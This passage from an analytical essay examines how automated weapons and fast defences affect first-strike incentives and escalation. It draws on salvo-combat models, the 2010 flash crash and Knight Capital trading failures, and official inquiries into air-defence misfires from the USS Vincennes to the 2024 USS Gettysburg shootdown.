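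Suppose two fleets have three ships each. Each ship can fire four missiles and intercept three, and one hit disables it. The first fleet to fire sends 12 missiles. The defenders intercept nine, and the other three disable all three ships. No ship is left to fire back, so the fleet that fires first wins without losing a ship. If each ship can intercept four missiles instead, the defenders stop all 12. Neither fleet can damage the other, so firing first gains nothing.

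The table shows both cases and a third in which the ships are tougher. In every row, each side has three ships with four missiles each.

| Interceptions per ship | Hits needed to disable a ship | Ships lost by the side that fires first | Ships lost by the side that fires second | Ships lost by each side if both fire at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

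One extra interception per ship removes the whole advantage. Hughes found that such sudden changes occur throughout the model and get worse as firepower grows relative to the number of hits ships can take. He also added a factor between 0 and 1 for how ready the defenders are. If a crew loses a quarter of its interceptions while waiting for approval, a ship that could stop four missiles stops only three, and its fleet is back in the first row. In that situation, automatic mode removes the attacker's reason to fire first, which is the best theoretical argument for using it.

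The result depends on Hughes's assumption that a defence stops every missile until it runs out of capacity, whereas real defences let some through. If each of the 12 interceptions had a 90 percent chance of success, at least one missile would get through 72 percent of the time, and with these fragile ships one is enough to disable a third of the fleet. Armstrong (2013), in *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire*, added chance to the equations and concluded that even a greatly superior fleet should prefer to fire first. The advantage can be large when each side can hurt the other. In one of his examples that leaves chance out, a fleet of four ships facing five similar ones loses all four if both sides fire together, but the equivalent of only 1.3 ships if it fires first.

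Firing first also requires finding the enemy first. Hughes illustrates this with the aircraft carriers of 1942, when one carrier's aircraft could typically disable one enemy carrier. If three carriers find two and attack first, they disable both and lose none. If the two attack first, only one of the three is left. Better sensors and faster processing of their data may therefore increase the advantage of striking first as much as faster missiles do.

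All of this concerns a single exchange at sea. Winning it does not necessarily win the war, and a government may have strong political reasons to let the other side fire first. Whether a naval advantage meets Fearon's condition for war depends on how much losing a fleet changes the chance of winning the whole conflict.

### When a defence protects the attacker

In the last row of the table, each ship can take three hits. The first salvo disables only one ship, and the two survivors fire back with eight missiles. The attacker's three ships can intercept nine, so they lose nothing. Without the first strike, they would have faced a full salvo, which they could not have stopped.

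If the attacker's ships could intercept only one missile each, five of the eight would hit, enough to disable more than one and a half of them. The attacker would then have lost more than it destroyed, so the attack was worthwhile only because of its defence.

The same reasoning applies to national missile defence, as the Ellsberg threshold shows. If a state with a D1 of 60 and a D2 of 100 gains interceptors that can prevent 40 units of damage in either case, D1 falls to 20 and D2 to 60, so the threshold drops from 60 percent to 33 percent. The state would suffer less in a war but would be quicker to start one. The threshold drops because the interceptors have a fixed capacity, so they prevent a larger share of the damage from a weakened retaliation than from a full first strike. A defence that stopped 40 percent of any attack would leave the threshold at 60 percent.

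Interceptors that guard missile bases and submarines' home ports have the opposite effect. If they save enough of a state's weapons to raise its rival's D1 from 60 to 80, the rival's threshold rises to 80 percent. The effect of a defence therefore depends heavily on what it protects, but one ship can do both jobs. An Aegis cruiser that guards a fleet against surprise attack can also guard that fleet after it has fired first.

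Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed this comparison late in the Cold War. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) weighed how badly a country would fare by striking first against how it would fare by waiting and risking an attack. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) added missile defences and concluded that a nationwide system on either side would generally make a first strike more tempting. Kent and Thaler thought a small system might avoid this if it could stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country but not a superpower's retaliation. The first phase of the defences the United States was then planning seemed to exceed that level.

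A modern government that wants a limited shield has the same problem. Its rivals will judge the shield by what it could stop after a first strike, and by how easily the government could enlarge it.

### The race to automate as a game

Arms races need a separate explanation, because a state can build faster forces without intending to attack anyone. Suppose two states each decide whether to keep a human check on their weapons or remove it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a similar choice for states competing to build AI with human-level abilities, and its numbers also suit this case. A higher number means more security for the state that is choosing.

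| | Check costs security: rival keeps its check | Check costs security: rival removes its check | Check costs nothing if both keep it: rival keeps its check | Check costs nothing if both keep it: rival removes its check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State keeps its check | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| State removes its check | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the two columns on the left, a human check makes a state slower and therefore weaker, so the state is better off removing the check whatever its rival does. Both states remove it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. To solve it, each state would have to be able to verify that the other had kept its check, and to punish it if it had not, because good intentions are not enough.

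In the two columns on the right, a state that removes its check while its rival keeps one gains nothing and takes on extra risk of accidents. Only one number has changed, from 4 to 2, but the states now face a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the other does. With these numbers, a state keeps its check as long as it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If neither state needed to remove its check even against a fully automated rival, there would be no race.

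Fearon thinks two governments should be able to solve a pure coordination problem by talking. That seems too hopeful here, because a government can easily say that a person approves every shot, but its rival can't see whether the software is in automatic mode. Reassurance would still be easier than enforcement, because neither side would have a reason to cheat.

The game the states are playing depends on what humans are asked to approve. Neither game fits interception very well. A ship under attack needs automatic mode if the incoming missiles are fast or numerous, whether or not the enemy's own interceptors wait for human approval. The race is between missiles and defences, so a treaty on human approval would not slow it unless the treaty also covered the missiles.

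The prisoner's dilemma fits better where two automated forces would hunt each other, as drones might, and the slower one loses. Leaders usually have hours to decide whether to widen a war, so a ten-minute check does little harm. Governments should find it easier to agree on human control of those decisions than on human control of interceptors. Nuclear weapons that might not survive a first strike are the exception.

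Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race. They argue that racing increases dangers for everyone, including the winner, and that one state's actions influence whether the other races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which they wrote with Rendall, applies this argument to war. It warns that an AI race would speed up military automation and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. The paper adds that automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot.

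### Does speed itself cause the danger?

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) draw on the Cold War and on experience with remotely controlled drones to argue that autonomous weapons will spread easily and are "bound to foment an arms race", which will make crises less stable and escalation more likely. Part of the reason, according to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, is that nobody can test beforehand or foresee how two enemies' autonomous systems will react to each other, as automated share trading has already shown. Swarms that are hard to detect could also threaten nuclear forces or their command systems, so a conventional clash could turn into a nuclear crisis.

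Scharre, whose CNAS report warned of a flash war, takes this view, as does some of Horowitz's work, including the 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how the fear of speed could do harm before any machine goes wrong. Leaders who think they could lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision may adopt launch on warning, or give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. This danger is more convincing than that of two sets of interceptors triggering each other, because it requires only frightened leaders rather than an unlikely series of machine errors.

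The case for fast defence rests on the second row of the naval table, where firing first gains nothing, and on the calming effect of having no losses to avenge. Horowitz makes the related argument that if warning software recognises a launch sooner, leaders regain some time and can think more carefully. That is true only if they use the time to check the warning, and don't just plan to respond earlier. It also depends on how far they trust the software. A future Petrov who trusted it too much might accept a false alarm, while leaders who trusted it too little might ignore a correct report that there was no attack.

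Caitlin Talmadge, an American political scientist, argues in *Emerging Technologies and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (2019) that new weapons rarely cause escalation by themselves and that much depends on what leaders are trying to achieve. Fearon's reading of 1914 partly supports her, since he finds that the political disadvantages of striking first still weighed against the military advantages until the end of the crisis.

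Horowitz comes close to this position in his 2026 article. He expects much to depend on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confident a state is that its forces would survive, the less reason it has to take risks with automation. By this reasoning, North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted than the United States to take those risks.

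He also doubts that AI will soon make those forces easy to destroy. An attacker would have to track many mobile launchers at once, pass their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved. Finding submarines would take a huge number of sensors, along with better batteries and electronics. These are good reasons for doubt, but Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability*, expects the perceived abilities of military AI to matter as much as the real ones. A government that wrongly thought its submarines were exposed would behave as if its threshold had fallen.

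For the major nuclear powers, the theory that emphasises survivable forces seems the most persuasive, because it explains why decades of faster missiles did not produce a first strike. It is less reassuring about states without secure retaliatory forces, or about clashes between ships and aircraft, where the naval model applies directly. The effect of speed is also hard to separate historically from everything else that kept the peace. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute the containment of Cold War proxy conflicts partly to leaders having hours to decide, but also to direct communication, shared nuclear red lines and patrons' loose control over their allies.

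The most useful evidence would come from crises in which both sides had fast, automated forces and both could still retaliate after a first strike. If speed itself is the danger, some of those crises should involve attacks that no leader ordered, or that leaders ordered because they believed they had no time to wait. If politics and survivable forces matter more, those crises should unfold much like slower ones with similar stakes, and leaders should take hours or days to reply even when the weapons can strike within minutes.

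The case for fast defence implies instead that a state should retaliate later and on a smaller scale when its defence stops most of an attack than when many weapons get through. Evidence that well-defended states attack more often because they have less to fear from retaliation would count against this case.

To tell these theories apart, investigators would need to know who or what acted first at each step, because a war fought by very fast machines can still begin for political reasons. Records showing that a machine attacked a new target before any person had decided to widen the fighting would be strong evidence for Altmann and Sauer's theory. A crisis that ended peacefully would be much weaker evidence, because all of these theories allow for that.

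## What automated financial markets show about fast systems reacting to each other

There are no records yet of two automated forces reacting to each other in war, but there are records of automated trading systems doing so in financial markets. Much of the writing on flash wars therefore relies on the flash crash of a single afternoon in 2010. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* all use it to illustrate how machines could turn a small disturbance into a large one. How well the comparison works depends on what each military system can do in response to the other.

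### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American shares and futures, reconstructed the crash in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the whole market over the previous minute, whatever the price.

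That rule tied the algorithm's selling to everyone else's trading. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began selling too. Each resale added to the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

The algorithm's sales keep growing if each contract it sells leads to more than about eleven trades in all. Suppose each contract leads to six trades. Nine percent of six is about half a contract, so the algorithm sells half a contract more in the next minute, then about a third, and the effect dies away. If each contract leads to twelve trades, it sells slightly more than one extra contract, and its sales increase until the order is finished. Schelling's spiral of false alarms has a similar threshold.

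Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used records identifying the account behind each E-mini trade and found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When only a few buy orders were left at the best price, their computers took them before slower traders could, which pushed the price down another step. This only speeds up small price changes on a calm day, but on 6 May 2010 it sped up a collapse, and traditional market makers, who normally buy when others want to sell, could not keep up. Over the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery, trading per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

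By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1 percent. Less than 1 percent of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4 percent. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind, because being faster gives no advantage during a pause and buyers have a chance to return together. The timing suggests that the pause helped the price recover, though a single recovery can't prove it.

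The pause applied only to futures. Traders who exploit price differences between markets had already carried the selling into shares, and some shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

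People still disagree about how much of the 2010 flash crash to blame on trading algorithms. *Preventing a flash war* calls high-frequency algorithms the "primary drivers", which goes further than Kirilenko and colleagues do. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' explanation had not convinced everyone in the business. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) uses a model to estimate that the original shock alone would have lowered prices by 3.5 percent, a figure that cannot be checked by observation. Prices actually fell 5.7 percent, which would make the algorithms' reactions responsible for about 39 percent of the fall. Even on this estimate, most of the fall came from the original shock, which began with a person's decision to sell.

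### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a single faulty system cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that activated the new software on the other servers activated this old code instead.

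The old code should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. But Knight had moved the function that counted the shares in 2005 and had not tested the old code since, so the server kept sending orders. Starting from 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes and cost Knight about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the system sending the orders. The technical team looked for the fault while trading continued. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

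These two cases suggest that people can fail to stop a fast system even when they have time to act, whereas writers on flash wars usually emphasise that machines act faster than people can react. The 2010 crash took 13 minutes to reach the pause, and Knight's staff had 45 minutes, far longer than a ship's crew gets against a missile. Knight's staff could have disconnected the system at any point, but they didn't know what was wrong with it, and Knight had no clear rule about when to disconnect first and investigate later.

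The SEC points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its system with the orders entering it. An air defence system could have a similar check that stopped it from firing if it had launched far more interceptors than the number of targets justified. A state could add this check without an enemy's agreement. But a battery that stops by mistake during a saturation attack may be destroyed, while a broker would only lose business for a while.

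### When the safeguards got in the way

Circuit breakers halt trading automatically after a large price move, whether or not anyone understands the cause. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes. After the 2010 crash, regulators added breakers for individual shares. The SEC approved the current version, "limit up-limit down", in 2012. According to the agency's *Investor Bulletin*, it blocks trades outside a band of permitted prices and halts trading in a share if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the Chicago exchange's version, which reacts when a price moves too far within a set time.

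These newer safeguards had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia. There were 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are funds that hold many shares but trade like a single share.

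Dealers normally value such a fund using the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, trading in many of those shares had halted or not yet begun, so dealers offered worse prices or pulled back from trading. The funds' prices then fell far enough to trigger trading halts in the funds too. A trader quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that repeated halts also kept the funds' prices from recovering.

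*Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a review of the day for the New York Stock Exchange, found that the halts helped to slow the selling. However, many dealers said they would have bought more but were held back by their own automatic risk limits and by fear of a market-wide halt or of exchanges cancelling their trades unpredictably. Each safeguard was reasonable by itself, but together they reduced buying when it was most needed.

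Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker did not trigger, because it relied on out-of-date prices. According to the SEC staff's account, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. For the others, the official index still used Friday's closing prices. It therefore showed a fall of no more than 5.2 percent, while the largest fund tracking the same index fell by 7.8 percent.

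The halts were probably a symptom of the disorder as well as a cause. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts in funds to a surge in trading and a shortage of willing buyers and sellers, much the same combination as in 2010. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds. Its detailed counts show that only 90 halted, although the covering memo mistakenly reverses this. Funds with more halts had wider gaps between buying and selling prices, but funds already in trouble were also more likely to halt.

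The same analysis compares three funds that all track the S&P 500. In two of them, which never halted or stayed close to the futures price, the gap grew to about six times its usual size. The third halted twice, and between the halts its gap exceeded 250 times the average. This is suggestive, but three funds on one morning are too small a sample to be conclusive.

Restarting trading after a halt was a particular weakness. ICI, the trade association for American investment funds, complained that exchanges had no common rules for it. The SEC later approved a more standard procedure in its *Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, partly to make a second halt less likely. Even this change required regulators with authority over every exchange and full records of the day.

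### What armed forces share with traders

The main similarity between automated markets and automated forces, which the Arms Control Association pointed to, is that nobody tests the systems together beforehand. Trading algorithms interact every working day, so their owners have many chances to learn, but automated forces might interact for the first time in a crisis. Like Knight Capital's trading software, they could also do serious damage before anyone understood the fault.

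But the Chicago exchange stopped every E-mini trader at the same moment, so no trader could take advantage of another's pause. War has no authority that can stop all sides at once, as CNAS warned, and *Preventing a flash war* concedes this even while proposing a military circuit breaker. If only one side stops, it may get hit. The events of 2015 also make such a breaker look harder to build than its supporters suggest, because the share index was wrong then, and a measure of "escalation" in battle would be far less reliable.

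Exchanges can cancel trades, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the market recovered quickly in 2010 and that a flash war might cause lasting catastrophe. The market recovered partly because the companies were worth about as much after the crash as before it, so investors could profit by buying their shares cheaply. A deadly clash causes real losses, which may give leaders reasons to keep fighting.

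Some differences between trading and war make runaway reactions less likely in war. Trading computers can send another order within milliseconds at almost no cost. Drones and missiles take time to reach their targets, and an attack drone that explodes on its target can't be used again. Trading algorithms trade all day, while orders forbid firing most weapons in a crisis. The 2010 crash is good evidence that fast systems can amplify each other's reactions, but it doesn't show how often armed forces would do so.

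### Drones at a border and interceptors at sea

The closest military equivalent would be two automated forces in constant contact, each permitted to attack the other. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which millions of drones guard hostile borders. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program stricter responses into the drones. One border violation triggers an automatic response that crosses a more serious boundary, and the responses escalate into a world war. In October 2025, Scharre described a milder version to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, with thousands of drones on each side adapting to the other along a whole front. He expected this to take several decades and thought cyberwarfare would automate fastest.

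Whether such a clash grows depends on how many new attacks each attack provokes. If one drone fires by mistake and every shot provokes three in reply, the fourth round of replies consists of 81 shots. If only one shot in three provokes a reply, the mistake leads on average to a total of half a shot more. Commanders can influence how many replies a shot provokes by deciding whether drones may return fire, and at what. Even the larger clash would end when the nearby drones ran out, unless the software could call in other forces or leaders chose to avenge the losses. The imagined world war therefore requires governments to give machines very broad permission in advance.

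Defence with interceptors that can hit only incoming missiles hardly resembles the 2010 crash, because every successful shot removes the reason for firing. If one of two hostile ships fired an interceptor at a false target, the other might shoot it down if it came too close, but then neither ship would have anything left to shoot at.

Many real systems fall between these extremes, because they can also shoot down aircraft or help locate whoever fired. Radar can create a feedback loop before anyone shoots. Suppose a ship automatically points its targeting radar at any aircraft that comes too close, the aircraft automatically locks its own radar on to the ship in response, and the ship's rules treat such a lock as the start of an attack. The ship would then shoot down the aircraft because of a reaction its own radar had caused.

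## Investigations of air defences that fired wrongly or failed to fire

Armed forces have often investigated air defences that fired at the wrong target or failed to fire at the right one. Their inquiries use radar recordings, radio logs and interviews, so they show in more detail than models do how people and machines share a decision when they have only minutes to make it.

### A Tornado that matched the description of a missile

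On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado as it began its descent to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, so the Patriot crew believed that they were the target.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry. The symbol on their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's radio query. They fired, as their self-defence rules allowed.

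The board found eight contributory factors. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the criteria were so broad that a jet descending towards an airfield could meet them. The board thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

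The board also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery had no proper link to headquarters. In its account, the crew launched the missile; the weapon did not fire by itself. Hawley puts more weight on automatic mode. He considers both Patriot shootings of 2003 "incidents waiting to happen" from the day crews first switched to that mode and assumed they needed to do nothing else. According to both accounts, the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

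US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reached a narrower conclusion, blaming the transponder and finding no negligence by the crew that fired, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair to the crew, but it doesn't explain why one silent transponder was enough to get a friendly jet shot down. FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained, while the British board called them fully trained. Both may be right, since the board criticised what the training covered.

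### An order to get ready

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any further launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, eleven days after the first shooting, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

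In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then switched on its seeker to search for the nonexistent missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

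CENTCOM gave a different account, in which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. CENTCOM did not explain how trained operators could mistake a jet for something so much faster. Hawley's account does explain this, because in it the radar track never came from the jet. Both accounts could be partly true if the same interference reached both batteries.

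In either version, agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. In the earlier example, a warning sensor's alarm means a one-in-three chance of a real attack. A second alarm from an independent sensor would raise that chance to 96 percent, but if the same fault caused both alarms, it would still be one in three. An operator who receives two matching reports usually can't tell whether they are independent.

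An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. CENTCOM decided against any punishment.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the invasion and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

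With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate system produces a large share of false targets. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would create about four false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile tracks on the screens would be friendly aircraft.

The panel concluded that the Army had set Patriot up for heavy missile attacks that never came. Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The panel wanted more operator control, better data sharing between air defences, and a lasting fix for the encrypted identification system. The identification system had already performed badly in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

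Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a working paper in 1992. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut crews' training and experience instead of preparing them better. In 2004 a general asked him how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley has an interest in having been right, but the Defense Science Board also criticised the trust in automation. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley writes that similar errors occurred in later tests when events did not follow the script.

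The Air Force's first remedy after the second shooting was to bar Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to request permission, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested.

### The airliner that was climbing

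The system aboard the USS Vincennes gave its crew correct information on 3 July 1988, whereas the system in both Patriot shootings had misinformed its crew. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. The cruiser's captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after first considering the aircraft a possible threat.

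Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* that the airliner was climbing at low speed inside a civilian air corridor. The crew of the Vincennes believed it was descending towards them at a fighter's speed, possibly to attack. The captain ordered two missiles fired, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people on board.

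The ship's screens showed the correct speed and altitude, and at least one other American ship nearby read the same data correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*. The inquiry suspected that stress and expectation had distorted what people saw. Once someone had identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14, others tended to fit later readings to that belief. The displays also made it harder to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, because they gave altitude as a number and an operator had to compare successive readings.

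Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the captain on the grounds that he never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. This standard treats an unidentified aircraft as hostile until someone shows otherwise, which protects the ship but endangers anyone who cannot show in time that they are not a threat. The Patriot crew that heard no reply from the Tornado reasoned in much the same way.

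### A radar with the wrong north

Iran made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020, when an air defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and air defence crews around Tehran were on high alert for reprisals. Less than a minute passed between detection and the first shot.

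The Ukrainian Week's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet blames misaligned air defence system* (2020) says that the Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner had moved their battery that morning and failed to recalibrate it. The battery detected the airliner but placed it 107 degrees from its true direction, a figure Iranian investigators later revised to 105. The operator mistook the airliner for an American missile and, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), fired without authorisation. The battery then fired a second missile.

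The procedure therefore required a superior to approve the shot, and the operator fired without that approval. Fear of an American attack probably mattered as much as the faulty alignment, which fits Schelling's point about fear and false alarms.

These findings deserve less confidence than the British ones, because Iran was investigating its own armed forces. Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021) quotes criticism that the final report "makes no attempt to answer critical questions". Prime Minister Justin Trudeau writes in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* that Iran was forced to admit firing the missile after Canada announced its intelligence findings. The Canadian analysis also examines why Iran left its airspace open that night, when closing it would have saved everyone on board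 regardless of the radar's condition.

### Defences that never fired

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The frigate's radar had tracked the jet for several minutes before it fired, but did not detect the missiles, which took roughly two minutes to arrive. A lookout saw the first missile only seconds before it struck. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and could not fire.

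The crew did not expect an attack, because the United States and Iraq were not enemies. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that the crew never used a weapon or a decoy to defend the ship, and he held the captain and the officer in charge of the combat centre responsible. The gun's automatic mode might have saved the ship, but only if the crew had also turned the ship, because the gun was mounted towards the stern and the ship's structure blocked its aim at missiles from ahead.

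After the attack on the USS Stark, the Navy stressed to its captains that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing. Just over a year later, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. No one can prove that the first disaster caused the second, but commanders in the Gulf had a recent example of how waiting to fire could get sailors killed.

A defence in automatic mode can also fail to fire. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area never engaged it. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the battery's clock. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second but could store the number one-tenth only approximately, with an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per count. After 100 hours of continuous running, it had made 3.6 million counts, and the error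 had grown to 0.34 seconds. A Scud moving at about 1,700 metres per second covers more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar therefore searched the wrong place, found nothing and dropped the track, so the crew had no engagement to approve or veto. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

### USS Gettysburg and two friendly jets

In the Red Sea in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement. One night, soon after a Houthi attack with drones and anti-ship missiles, the cruiser fired two missiles within about a minute at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

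The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* details the technical failures that the Navy's 152-page investigation found. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had repeatedly dropped out. The cruiser's identification system was failing intermittently, and the people on watch did not know. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. Because of these failures, the jets appeared as "unknown", and some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

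Investigators still held the captain responsible. They called his decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", and found that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation. The published accounts describe a human decision, with no sign that the ship fired automatically. They also omit how many seconds he had to decide.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's battle watch captain then went almost five minutes without ordering a cease-fire. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute of the first sign of trouble, so only an order given within seconds could have prevented the second shot. But the cruiser had also targeted a third jet, and for several minutes no one gave an order to protect it.

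U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The criticism of training is well founded, because the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. But the summary does not mention the software, so anyone who read only the summary would think the shooting was a purely human failure. A Navy officer told The War Zone and other reporters that the identification fault had affected ships throughout the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting such Aegis problems.

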